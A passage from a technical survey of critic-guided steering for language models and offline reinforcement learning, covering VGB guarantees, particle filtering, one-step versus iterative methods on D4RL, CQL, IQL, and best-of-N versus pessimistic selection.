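The weaker guarantee for VGB requires the critic to be accurate on prefixes of ideal outputs, but a developer can most easily test a critic on base-policy outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small average error on base-policy outputs is not enough. Their proof uses the hidden-code example described earlier, in which the critic is exact for the first 20 of 40 bits but has not learned the code that the last 20 should match.

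The problem has about a million versions, one for each possible code. In every version, once an output has begun with 20 zeros, the critic gives every longer prefix of that output the same score, about one millionth.

The proof has three steps.

1. *The critic passes the test.* On the full coded output, the true score is about a million times the critic's. But the base policy writes that output with probability 2^−40, so it adds only 2^−40 × 2^20, or one millionth, to the average ratio of true score to critic's score. The same calculation gives the same excess at every position after the first 20. The critic never overestimates, so the average of the inverse ratio is at most 1.

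2. *The critic contains no information about the code.* Its scores for the first 20 bits are the same for every code, and so are its later scores. The base policy is the same too. Any algorithm that uses only these two must produce the same distribution of outputs in all million versions.

3. *One distribution can't suit every version.* The million coded outputs are all different, so their probabilities under the algorithm add up to at most 1. At least one has a probability of one millionth or less. In the version where that output contains the right code, the ideal policy would produce it just over half the time.

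More computation doesn't help, because the critic doesn't contain the missing information. An algorithm that can check the true reward could find the code, but only by trying about half a million candidates on average. For outputs of H bits, there are 2^(H/2) candidates, so no efficient algorithm succeeds, even if it can check the true reward.

Under the ideal policy, the same average ratio is about 500,000 instead of 1.000001. Nearly all of the difference comes from the coded output, which is 2^39 times as likely under the ideal policy as under the base policy.

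When rewards are 0 or 1, the telescoping argument rules this out unless the base policy almost never succeeds, as in the hidden-code construction. If the base policy succeeds with probability p, the ideal policy is at most 1/p times as likely as the base policy to produce any given output or prefix. A ratio that averages 1 + ε over base-policy prefixes therefore averages at most (1 + ε)/p over ideal ones, which meets the condition for VGB's weaker guarantee. At p = 0.05 the guarantee applies, but (1 + ε)/p is at least 20, and the number of steps depends on its sixth power.

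Keeping absolute errors small is also not enough. Suppose that only one sequence of 40 bits earns a reward, and that the critic scores every prefix 0 for the first 20 bits and is exact after that. No score is wrong by more than one millionth, yet an algorithm would have to guess the first 20 bits correctly by chance before seeing a score above 0. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the condition for the weaker guarantee holds if every error is at most ε times the base policy's success rate and the developer adds that limit to every score. The addition keeps the algorithm from ruling out a promising prefix, but the developer must estimate how often the base policy succeeds.

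### Carrying many partial outputs

VGB corrects one output at a time, so its steps can't run in parallel. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse particle filtering, which extends N partial outputs in parallel. Each round adds a token from the base policy to every partial output, then weights each output by its new score divided by its old one. The next round starts from N copies drawn in proportion to these weights, so promising partial outputs tend to multiply and poor ones to disappear. A late critic does less harm here than in ordinary steering, because a bad token still lowers its copy's weight one round later.

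The total variation distance from the ideal distribution is at most

√(H² C (D + 1)/N),

where C is the largest token ratio between the ideal and base policies, and D bounds the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far the critic's weighting of partial outputs is from the correct one. Errors in D don't multiply along an output. In the three-letter task with ε = 0.1, only the last letter of a prefix affects the critic's error, so D is about 0.002 at any length.

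For 400 letters and a distance of 0.1, a sharper version of the bound requires about 26 million copies with an inexact critic, compared with 24 million with an exact one, so nearly all of the copies are due to the method rather than the critic's error. The true requirement may be much lower, but Golowich and colleagues prove that even with an exact critic, the number of copies must grow at least as fast as √H, whereas ordinary steering would need only one. With a single copy, particle filtering returns a base-policy output because it has no other copies to choose from. A variant that accepts or rejects each new token according to its score removes this weakness.

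Particle filtering takes a number of rounds proportional to H, whereas VGB takes at least H² sequential steps. The paper also proves that if a method uses only current scores and never looks ahead, the number of copies it needs must grow with length, at least as fast as log H/log log H, even when the critic is always within a constant factor of the truth. It further shows that a run of VGB can be matched to a run of a particular particle filter. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a broader family of random walks that can return to earlier states.

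Another way to limit the build-up is to consult the critic less often. *ETS* (2026) reweights and resamples a set of candidates at each guidance step, and its error bound grows in proportion to the number of these steps. The bound assumes the same scoring error at every step, so it doesn't imply that a single selection at the end is best. If scores are more accurate at some points than at others, the best schedule depends on where those points are.

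Golowich and colleagues tested whether their theory predicts performance. In a task where outputs from one prompt had to match the output distribution of another, both the token ratio and the critic's divergence correlated strongly with the sampling error. On 500 competition maths problems, particle filtering with 32 copies was more accurate than the best of 32 complete outputs on most problems. But critics with a larger estimated divergence from the correct weighting often gave higher accuracy. The bounds address only how closely the samples match the ideal distribution, which is a different goal from finding a right answer, as the three-letter task showed.

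## One step or many: the evidence from offline reinforcement learning

A developer worried about a critic's accuracy on guided outputs could train a new critic for each new policy, but this is hard when the only data come from the original policy. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a better policy from a fixed dataset without trying actions in the environment, is the field that has studied this situation most closely. The policy that collected the data is called the behaviour policy, and it corresponds to the base policy π0.

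A one-step method estimates the behaviour policy's Q, uses it to improve the policy once, and stops. A multi-step method goes on to estimate the improved policy's Q from the same data (off-policy evaluation), improves the policy again, and repeats.

The two methods differ in one term of the critic's training target. Temporal-difference learning fits Q(s,a) to

r + γ Q(s′,a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. To evaluate the behaviour policy, the algorithm takes a′ from the dataset, which also records what happened afterwards. To evaluate a new policy, it takes the action that this policy would choose at s′, which may appear nowhere in the data. The target then depends on the critic's guess about an untried action, and later targets build on that guess.

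Critics fitted to complete observed returns, as most critics for text are, avoid such guesses. *GTRL* (2026) notes that they inherit no error from earlier estimates, but they estimate the value of the behaviour policy rather than that of the best policy. They can also learn slowly. A temporal-difference critic that used recorded next actions reached 90% success in *QPILOTS* (2026), ahead of one fitted to complete returns, on a robot task where new data kept arriving.

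Repeated evaluation therefore reduces target error but risks adding fitting error. The case for a single step depends on errors in the estimates, because with exact values there would be no reason to stop early. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* that fully solving the decision problem within a given set of states does at least as well as taking one greedy action and then following the old policy.

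### The D4RL comparison

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared three training schedules. Their one-step algorithm trained a critic of the behaviour policy for two million updates, then trained one new policy against that critic. The multi-step version ran five rounds of policy improvement and re-evaluation. The iterative version, which resembles most published methods, alternated small updates, making two to the critic for each one to the policy. All three updated the policy 100,000 times and penalised its KL divergence from the behaviour policy.

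The tests used D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random movement and 100 matches an expert. Medium data come from a partly trained policy, medium-expert data add an expert's recordings, and random data come from an untrained policy. The table shows mean scores over ten training runs.

| Robot and data | One step | Five steps | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
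| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

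On medium data, one step averaged 74.8 across the three robots, compared with 56.6 for five steps and 59.0 for iteration. On random data the order reversed, with averages of 6.9 for one step, 11.4 for five steps and 10.4 for iteration, although no method learned to move well. Unstable training caused some of the multi-step methods' lower scores. On Walker2d with medium-expert data, the standard error was 15.9 for five steps and 0.1 for one.

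The researchers also tried two other ways to improve the policy once. One samples several actions from an imitation of the behaviour policy and takes the highest-scoring one. The other imitates the dataset's actions, weighting each exponentially by its advantage, which amounts to fitting a network to the tilting rule. The best of the three one-step variants beat the best previously published iterative result on 10 of 16 datasets. The largest shortfall was again on random data, where the best one-step score for HalfCheetah was 6.9, compared with the published 35.4.

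To get these scores, the researchers tried six settings of the parameter that limits each algorithm's departure from the behaviour policy, tested the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the best setting. Every algorithm got the same number of tries, so the ranking is reasonably fair, but a developer who can't test policies would get worse results. Iterative algorithms would probably lose more than one-step ones. On HalfCheetah with medium data, one-step scores changed little with the setting, while the iterative algorithm often began to learn and then collapsed unless the penalty was strong.

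### Why repeated evaluation failed

Brandfonbrener and colleagues separate two causes, distribution shift and repeated exploitation of the same errors. To measure distribution shift, they saved 90 policies from different points in iterative training on HalfCheetah. For each policy, they trained a critic from scratch on fresh data from an imitation of the behaviour policy. They compared each critic's predictions with the returns from actual rollouts, starting from 1,000 state-action pairs in the original dataset.

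The critic's mean squared error rose with the policy's KL divergence from the behaviour policy. The starting pairs came from the dataset, so unfamiliar first actions can't explain the increase. The difficulty was predicting what the new policy would do afterwards. A strong penalty kept the error low, but it also kept the policy so close to the behaviour policy that the original critic was about as useful as a new one.

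The second cause arises when each round reuses the same data. Suppose the data make an action look better than it is, and by the same amount in every round. The mistake then acts like an extra reward:

estimated Q of π = true Q of π + expected discounted sum of the errors that π meets.

Each round moves the policy towards actions with positive errors, so the second term grows.

For example, suppose a robot can leave a building and collect a reward of 0.5, or enter a room where it can repeatedly press a button or wait. Neither action in the room earns anything, but by chance the data make each press look worth 0.1. The behaviour policy presses 20% of the time, so it appears to earn an average of 0.02 per step. With γ = 0.9, its critic estimates the value of being in the room as 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and of entering as 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A policy that takes the top-scoring action therefore leaves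 and collects 0.5, although it would press the button every time if it were in the room.

A second round evaluates this new policy. Pressing every time gives the room an estimated value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so entering has an estimated value of 0.9. The next policy therefore enters the room and gets no reward.

If the button really gave a reward of 0.1, the same calculation would be correct, and the second round would raise the return from 0.5 to 0.9. Repeated evaluation spreads real and mistaken rewards in the same way, so whether it helps depends on how large the mistakes are compared with the rewards the first round missed.

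Brandfonbrener and colleagues found signs of this second cause in the HalfCheetah runs. Critics trained during the runs tended to overestimate the policy's returns, while critics trained independently on fresh data did not, even though their squared error also rose as the policy moved away. Distribution shift alone would have biased both kinds of critic.

In their simulated grid, whether one round of improvement or several worked better depended on the behaviour policy. One round gave the best policy when the behaviour policy moved optimally 20% of the time and at random otherwise. When the researchers replaced the optimal moves with the worst possible ones, which led towards the walls with noisy rewards, several rounds did far better than one. The new behaviour policy visited the noisy squares more often, so the data gave better estimates of their rewards. It also reached the rewarding corner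 less often, so its Q was less useful for getting there.

### Which data favour iteration

Brandfonbrener and colleagues infer from these results that iteration suits large datasets with broad coverage of states and actions, while one step suits narrower data from a policy that is already fairly good. They offer this as a guide and say they have no theory of exactly when each method works better.

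They tested the idea by mixing random and medium data for HalfCheetah while keeping the dataset the same size. Iteration did better on purely random data, but one step overtook it with a surprisingly small share of medium data. A mostly random dataset with a little medium data still covers nearly everything the purely random one did, so the result suggests that the quality of the behaviour policy matters at least as much as coverage.

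Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, examined the same question with their own implementations. The table gives total scores for four groups of tasks. IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates the value of the best actions in the data, and SAC (soft actor-critic) is an iterative algorithm with no penalty for choosing actions outside the data. RL Unplugged, a second benchmark, uses a different scoring scale.

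| Tasks | Imitation | One step | IQL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (9) | 469.6 | 675.6 | 690.2 | 91.1 |
| D4RL kitchen (3) | 150.4 | 181.7 | 153.4 | 1.4 |
| D4RL AntMaze (6) | 98.5 | 115.2 | 384.0 | 0.1 |
| RL Unplugged (6) | 1,730.4 | 2,038.4 | 3,076.9 | 3,089.7 |

SAC, an unconstrained algorithm, failed almost completely on D4RL but was among the best methods on RL Unplugged, whose data come from an agent's whole course of learning. Such data include many of the mistakes whose values an iterative method might otherwise have to estimate without data. The difference in SAC's results therefore supports the coverage condition.

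AntMaze shows a different weakness of one-step methods. A four-legged robot has to cross a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. The one-step method scored 62.4 on the simplest maze but at most 0.9 on the two large-maze datasets, where IQL scored about 46. This is probably because the behaviour policy seldom reaches a distant goal, so its Q-function hardly distinguishes good first moves from bad ones. Kakade and Langford's chain of states has the same problem.

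One-step methods can still do better than any recorded attempt. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) describes a controller for industrial plants that scores each candidate action as if past operating practice would continue after it. The controller chooses again at every state, so it can combine good actions from different historical runs. In a large maze, though, this works only if the critic can rank good actions above worse ones far from the goal.

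### Between one step and many

A heavily penalised iterative method can end up with the one-step policy. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a critic with a penalty that lowers its scores for actions that the new policy π favours more than the behaviour policy π0 did. They assume a finite number of states and actions, positive rewards, exact training targets and a cross-entropy loss. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the critic converges to

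Q(s,a) π0(a|s)/π(a|s),

where Q belongs to the behaviour policy. Averaging this score over π's actions gives the behaviour policy's V(s), because π cancels. However many rounds the algorithm runs, the critic keeps evaluating the behaviour policy.

The method then chooses π to maximise the average logarithm of the score, which equals E_π[log Q] − KL(π‖π0). The best π is proportional to π0(a|s) Q(s,a), by the argument behind the tilting rule. If Q is a probability of success, this is the base policy conditioned on success.

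Practical methods don't meet these assumptions, but Eysenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in CQL (conservative Q-learning), a common method that penalises the critic. In a grid designed to make the one-step method choose badly, CQL with a moderate penalty made the same mistakes. On each of four D4RL datasets, the one-step critic underestimated the final policy's returns, as expected if that policy is better than the one the critic evaluates. The CQL critic overestimated the returns on two of the four, although in theory it should underestimate them.

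Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, studied a different kind of intermediate method, which splits one update into several smaller ones. They began with TD3+BC, an iterative method whose policy maximises the critic's score minus a penalty for distance from the dataset's actions. A parameter T sets the size of the update, and a larger T weakens the penalty. Their version trains a chain of K policies, each with an update of size T/K, and uses only the last one to act. The first policy stays close to the dataset's actions, and each later one stays close to the policy before it. They call this shift in reference point re-centring.

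Splitting an update into several smaller ones can reach points that no single update reaches. One of their examples reduces x₁²/2 + x₂² from the starting point (1, 1), with a penalty on squared distance. An update of size h moves the point to (1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h)), so two updates of size 1 move it to (1/4, 1/9). A single update brings the first coordinate to 1/4 only when h = 3, which brings the second to 1/7.

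When a developer steers text by tilting, splitting one update into several makes a difference only if the critic changes between them, because the exponential factors multiply. With the same critic's scores f, K updates of size T/K multiply the base probabilities by exp(Tf) before rescaling, just as one update of size T does.

Choi and colleagues tested chains of up to four policies on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with four training runs for each setting. The table shows average scores.

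| Policies in the chain | T up to 1.5 | T from 2.5 to 10 | T from 12 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD3+BC) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

Splitting a small update into several steps made little difference. For larger updates, longer chains scored much higher, but partly because the critic changed too. The first policy in the chain supplies the next actions for the critic's training targets. In a chain of four, this policy makes a quarter of the total update, so it and the critic train as they would in ordinary TD3+BC at T/4.

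In the middle range of T, that first policy averaged 70.4, compared with 41.9 for TD3+BC at the full T and 79.6 for the last policy in the chain. The first policy therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement. The remaining 9.1 points have a 95% interval from −5.4 to 23.6, so it is uncertain whether the later policies raised or lowered the score.

To isolate the effect of re-centring, the researchers also trained chains of four policies in which the third and fourth stayed close to the first instead of to their immediate predecessors. Re-centring changed the average score by −0.73 points, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.1. The effect varied widely, from a gain of 24.9 points on Hopper with medium data to a loss of 32.8 on HalfCheetah with expert data.

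The benefit also shrinks when each method can use an update size that suits it, so splitting the update mainly makes a badly chosen size less damaging. Choi and colleagues chose the best T for each method on two robots and tested it on the third. Chains of four averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC averaged 74.8. The chains scored 17.1 points higher on Hopper and 8.9 points lower on HalfCheetah.

Their experiments with IQL critics hold value learning fixed, because IQL's training targets use only the dataset's actions. The results were still mixed. With weighted imitation, longer chains did better on Hopper with medium-replay data (everything recorded while training a policy to medium level) when T was near 2.5. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, longer chains collapsed at T = 1.5, while a single policy still scored well. With a rule that follows the critic's gradient, longer chains raised the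 nine-dataset average at intermediate values of T, but the gain disappeared at the largest value. Splitting can help without changing the critic, but no chain length worked reliably across datasets.

### Learning values and using them

A policy may perform poorly because its critic is poor or because of poor policy extraction, the step that turns the critic's scores into actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, separated these two causes in 15,488 training runs over eight environments. They trained critics of the behaviour policy and IQL critics, then extracted policies from each in three ways. The table shows scores, averaged over different amounts of training data, for two of the extraction methods, weighted imitation and a gradient method that raises the critic's score while staying near the data.

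| Task | Behaviour critic, weighted imitation | Behaviour critic, gradient | IQL, weighted imitation | IQL, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL Walker | 94 | 193 | 99 | 191 |
| ExORL Cheetah | 78 | 131 | 71 | 101 |
| Kitchen | 79 | 83 | 80 | 86 |
| AntMaze, large | 0 | 0 | 12 | 17 |

On the Walker task, changing the extraction method doubled the score, while changing the critic had almost no effect. The exception was AntMaze, where the behaviour critic scored zero with every extraction method. This again suggests that the critic's values contained too little information about the distant goal.

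The ExORL results also complicate the advice to iterate when coverage is broad. Exploratory policies collected those datasets, which are diverse and mostly far from optimal, yet the behaviour critic did as well as IQL on Walker and better on Cheetah. Kang and colleagues found the opposite on RL Unplugged, where one step did much worse than IQL. Both their one-step method and their IQL used weighted imitation, the weaker extraction method in Park and colleagues' tests, so extraction alone can't explain the gap. The distance to the reward may matter as much as coverage, since one-step methods fail most clearly in the large mazes.

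In weighted imitation, a network has to learn the tilted policy from a finite set of recorded actions. A few actions with very large exponential weights can dominate training and make the network overfit. Steering a language model avoids this problem because the model gives the base probabilities directly, so a developer can apply the tilt exactly to every candidate token that the critic scores. Poor steering of text is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the critic or the steering strength than poor results in these robot tasks are.

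Even a well-extracted policy may act badly in states that the data don't cover. Park and colleagues took policies trained offline, trained them further online in six environments, and compared their actions with those of expert policies. In many cases, the online training brought the policy closer to the expert in the states that the policy itself visited, but its error on states from the dataset stayed flat. Error in the visited states also predicted performance best. These are errors in the policy, not the critic, but they follow the same pattern as shift error.

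Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose training a policy purely to imitate the data, freezing it, and using a critic to choose among several of its proposed actions at each step. On 30 simulated control tasks with an IQL critic, this raised the average success rate to 68.5%, from 47.9% for a policy trained against the critic. The critic is still trained to estimate the returns of a better policy than the behaviour policy, so the method is one-step only in how it uses the values.

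One reason for freezing the policy is to stop it drifting from the data. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues marked a region that should contain about 95% of the imitation policy's actions. Of that policy's actions, 6.8% fell outside the region, compared with 16.8% and 31.3% for two policies trained against critics.

However, most of the improvement may come from reranking itself. On a puzzle task, the policy trained against the critic succeeded 32.0% of the time alone and 71.6% when the critic chose among four of its proposals. The frozen policy's best result was 78.2%, with 16 proposals. The standard deviations were 10.6 and 7.7 points, so there is only weak evidence on this task that freezing adds to the benefit of reranking.

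As with text, ranking too many candidates can favour those the critic overrates. On a task with two cubes, the frozen policy's success rate rose from 5.3% with one candidate to 77.1% with four, then fell to 62.4% with 32. The critic and the imitation policy were the same throughout.

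## Conservative critics and restricted steering

There are two ways to stop a steering rule from favouring options that the critic overrates. A developer can train the critic to give lower scores where it has little training data, or leave the scores unchanged and limit how much they can influence the steering rule.

### Lowering the scores of rare actions

The best-known method of the first kind is CQL. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to minimise

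α {E_s[log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)] − E_(s,a)[Q(s,a)]} + ½ E_(s,a)[(Q(s,a) − y)²],

where the averages are over the dataset and y is the usual training target. The last term is ordinary regression. The first is a smooth version of the maximum, so it pushes down the highest scores at each recorded state, whether or not the data contain those actions. The middle term pushes up the scores of recorded actions. For common actions the two pushes roughly cancel, while rare actions mostly get the downward one. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty.

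If the critic can fit each score separately and the targets are observed rewards, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = r̄(a) − α [μ(a)/π0(a) − 1],

where r̄(a) is the average reward observed after action a, and μ(a) is exp Q(a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions. The rarer an action is under the base policy, the more its score falls.

Suppose a base policy has three possible next tokens. Token C is rare, and the few samples that contain it happened to do well, so the unpenalised critic greatly overrates it. The last column shows the scores with α = 0.04.

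| Token | Base probability | True Q | Unpenalised score | CQL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

If the base policy writes everything after this token, the success rate is 53.6% without steering. Tilting at η = 0.1 with the unpenalised scores picks C 40% of the time and lowers success to 49.8%. Tilting with the CQL scores almost never picks C and raises success to 55.9%.

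The penalty depends on how rare C is, not on whether its score is wrong. If C really succeeded 90% of the time, the critic would have the same training data and produce the same scores. Unpenalised steering would then reach 69.8%, and steering with CQL 56.0%.

### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove several lower bounds of different scope. Without the middle term of the loss, every score is at most the true Q if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. With the middle term, individual scores can be too high, as A's is in the table. The bound then applies only to the mean score under the policy being evaluated, and only when the penalty targets that policy's own actions. For the version with the smooth maximum, the policy must also change slowly between updates. The proofs cover critics that store each score separately and some simple function approximators, but not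 deep networks, which Kumar and colleagues leave to future work.

Under the base policy, the penalty averages zero, so the mean score does not change. For any other policy π, the mean score falls by α times the chi-squared divergence, Σ_a π(a)²/π0(a) − 1, if the penalty targets π and rewards are observed directly. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the gap in the same way and notes that it is zero when the two policies match.

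A lower bound alone does not help steering, because steering depends only on differences between scores. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, for large enough α, CQL widens the gap between the scores of the data policy's actions and those of the actions the penalty targets. In the example, the gap between B and C changed from −0.30 to +0.24.

The penalty also applies only at states in the dataset. It guards against an unusual token after a familiar prefix, but not against errors on a prefix that already contains many unusual choices. Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the final policy can perform than the data policy, but this limit is loose for states that are rarely visited. Most long text prefixes occur only once, so the limit provides little assurance for text.

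In their tests on simulated robots, CQL did best where the data mixed good and bad behaviour. On three datasets that combined random and expert recordings, it scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5, while the best earlier methods scored 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. On data from a single policy, it scored about the same as the best earlier methods. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL's scores on two such mixtures fell as the share of random data rose. One would expect this from a penalty on rare actions, since good actions become rare when most of the data are random.

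### Training without unseen actions

CQL has to evaluate actions outside the data to lower their scores. IQL (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, 2021) avoids evaluating them during training. It fits V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error, weighted τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when Q is below. It then fits Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error. At τ = 0.5, V is the mean Q-value under the data policy, so the critic evaluates that policy. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the Q-value of the best action the data policy could take.

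In the left-or-right example, the base policy takes the successful route 5% of the time after a right turn. The fitted V there satisfies

0.05 τ (1 − V) = 0.95 (1 − τ) V,

which gives 0.05 at τ = 0.5, 0.32 at τ = 0.9 and 0.84 at τ = 0.99. A left turn is worth 0.1 at every τ, so at τ = 0.9 the critic already prefers the right turn. IQL therefore changes the critic's target as well as avoiding unseen actions. In this example, τ of about 0.98 reproduces the soft value of 0.70 at η = 0.1.

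Training Q with ordinary squared error averages over the environment's random responses, so Q does not overrate actions like the lottery ticket discussed earlier. Kostrikov and colleagues introduced the separate V because a single asymmetric regression would also give too much value to lucky transitions.

IQL protects against errors on unseen actions only during training. Kostrikov and colleagues obtain their policy by weighted imitation, which also uses only recorded actions, but a steering rule requires scores for every candidate token, including tokens that rarely or never appear in the data at that point. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) adapts IQL to text under the name ILQL. It uses the learned values to tilt the base policy directly instead of training a separate policy. IQL's critic training alone leaves a calibration problem at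 this step, so ILQL adds a CQL-style conservative penalty to fix it.

Both methods are sensitive to implementation details. Kang and colleagues found five changes to IQL's official settings, including a higher τ, that each cut its total score on D4RL's locomotion tasks by 14% to 17%. For CQL, better settings raised the total from 698.5 to 731.9, but changing how the policy represents its actions lowered it by 17%.

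### Disagreement among critics

A third approach trains several critics on the same data from different random starting points and treats disagreement among them as a sign of sparse data. The steering rule can use the lowest of their scores or the mean minus a multiple of the spread.

Taking the lowest score works to the extent that the critics make different mistakes. Suppose four critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their lowest score for a token is on average about 0.10 below their mean. If all four also overrate token C by 0.5 because they learned from the same few lucky samples, its lowest score is still about 0.80, and C ranks first.

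Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with the minimum of several critics on three datasets for the simulated Hopper robot. The table shows the predicted value of each method's final policy minus its true value.

| Dataset | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

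Going from two critics to 20 greatly reduced the overestimates, but the value estimates were still useless. Errors this large come from iterative training. A text critic trained on final rewards to predict a success probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the table overstates the danger for text, although shared errors are still a problem.

The process-verifier tests described earlier give some evidence that uncertainty is informative for text, but one verifier scored an incorrect step so highly that only a large penalty would correct the score.

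### Limiting what the rule can choose

The simplest restriction on steering is top-k, which considers only the k most likely tokens. In the example above, k = 2 removes C, and tilting at η = 0.1 with the unpenalised scores then gives 56.3% success, slightly more than CQL. Top-k needs no retraining, but like CQL, it would discard C even if C were the best token.

A softer limit is to draw K candidates from the base policy and steer only among them. As with best-of-N, no candidate can become more than K times as likely as it was under the base policy.

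Both restrictions act on one token at a time, so preferences among common tokens can still multiply into a huge density ratio over a long output. Top-k therefore reduces selection errors at prefixes similar to the critic's training data but does little to stop generation from gradually drifting towards dissimilar ones.

The KL penalty in the tilting rule limits total drift, but it barely penalizes a small chance of an extremely unusual output, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to an output that the base policy produces once in 100 million attempts. The density ratio for that output is a million, but the KL divergence can be as low as 0.13.

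The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. Let C_π be the mean of π(y)/π0(y) over outputs drawn from π, which is one plus the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|e| ≤ √(C_π E_π0[e²]).

In the example, C_π is about 10,000, so a root mean squared error of 0.01 on base-policy outputs could become an average error of 1 under the new policy. A limit on the chi-squared divergence directly limits this growth.

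### Why more samples can lower the true reward

Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which determines both how many good outputs are available and how strongly selection favors high scores. Suppose half of a base policy's outputs are correct. A reward model scores 99.9% of outputs exactly, giving correct ones 1 and wrong ones 0, but it gives the remaining 0.1%, which are all wrong, a score of 1.1. Best-of-N chooses a correct output if the samples include at least one correct output and no overrated ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.499^N.

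| N | Chance that the chosen output is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 8 | 98.8% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this effect in general. Let ε be the reward model's root mean squared error on base-policy outputs, R the largest possible reward, and C the average density ratio, as defined above, of some good policy. They prove that once N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most a constant times

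R C log(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparison policy's. The second term rises because, as shown earlier, selection can multiply the mean squared error by up to N. Huang and colleagues construct problems where the loss grows this fast, apart from logarithmic factors.

With the best choice of N, the upper bound on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and best-of-N provably can't do better in general. The best bound any method can achieve is proportional to ε. Leaving out constants and the other factors, an error of ε = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for an ideal method.

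### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches the better rate. It approximates the policy with the highest predicted reward after a chi-squared penalty of strength β, which has the form

π(y) = π0(y) max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β},

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The method has three steps:

1. Draw N outputs from the base policy and choose λ so that the weights max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β} average 1.
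2. Go through a set of N outputs, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
3. Return the first accepted output, or one extra base-policy sample if none passes.

The weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the example with β = 0.1, λ is 0.80. Correct outputs become 1.99 times as likely and overrated ones 2.99 times as likely, so the result is correct 99.7% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't change this, because the method stops at the first output it accepts, which takes three samples on average. With β = 0.01, the result is still correct 98.8% of the time. Tilting complete outputs exponentially at η = 0.01 would make it correct 2.2% of the time, although β and η are not on the same scale.

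For any fixed β and a large enough N, the shortfall is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

Setting β to ε/√C reduces all three terms to the best possible rate. This bound doesn't worsen as N grows. Huang and colleagues note that the actual reward can still fall with N if it starts above the bound, so the bound guarantees a minimum reward but not steady improvement. Developers seldom know ε or C, so they have to tune β instead.

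They tested the method with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to the unsteered model, with errors of about one point.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
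| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism clearly helped only with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than no selection. Across GSM8K and two other test sets, pessimism had a higher average than best-of-N in eight of 12 comparisons, but most differences were within the error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192. A smaller N might have closed much of the gap.

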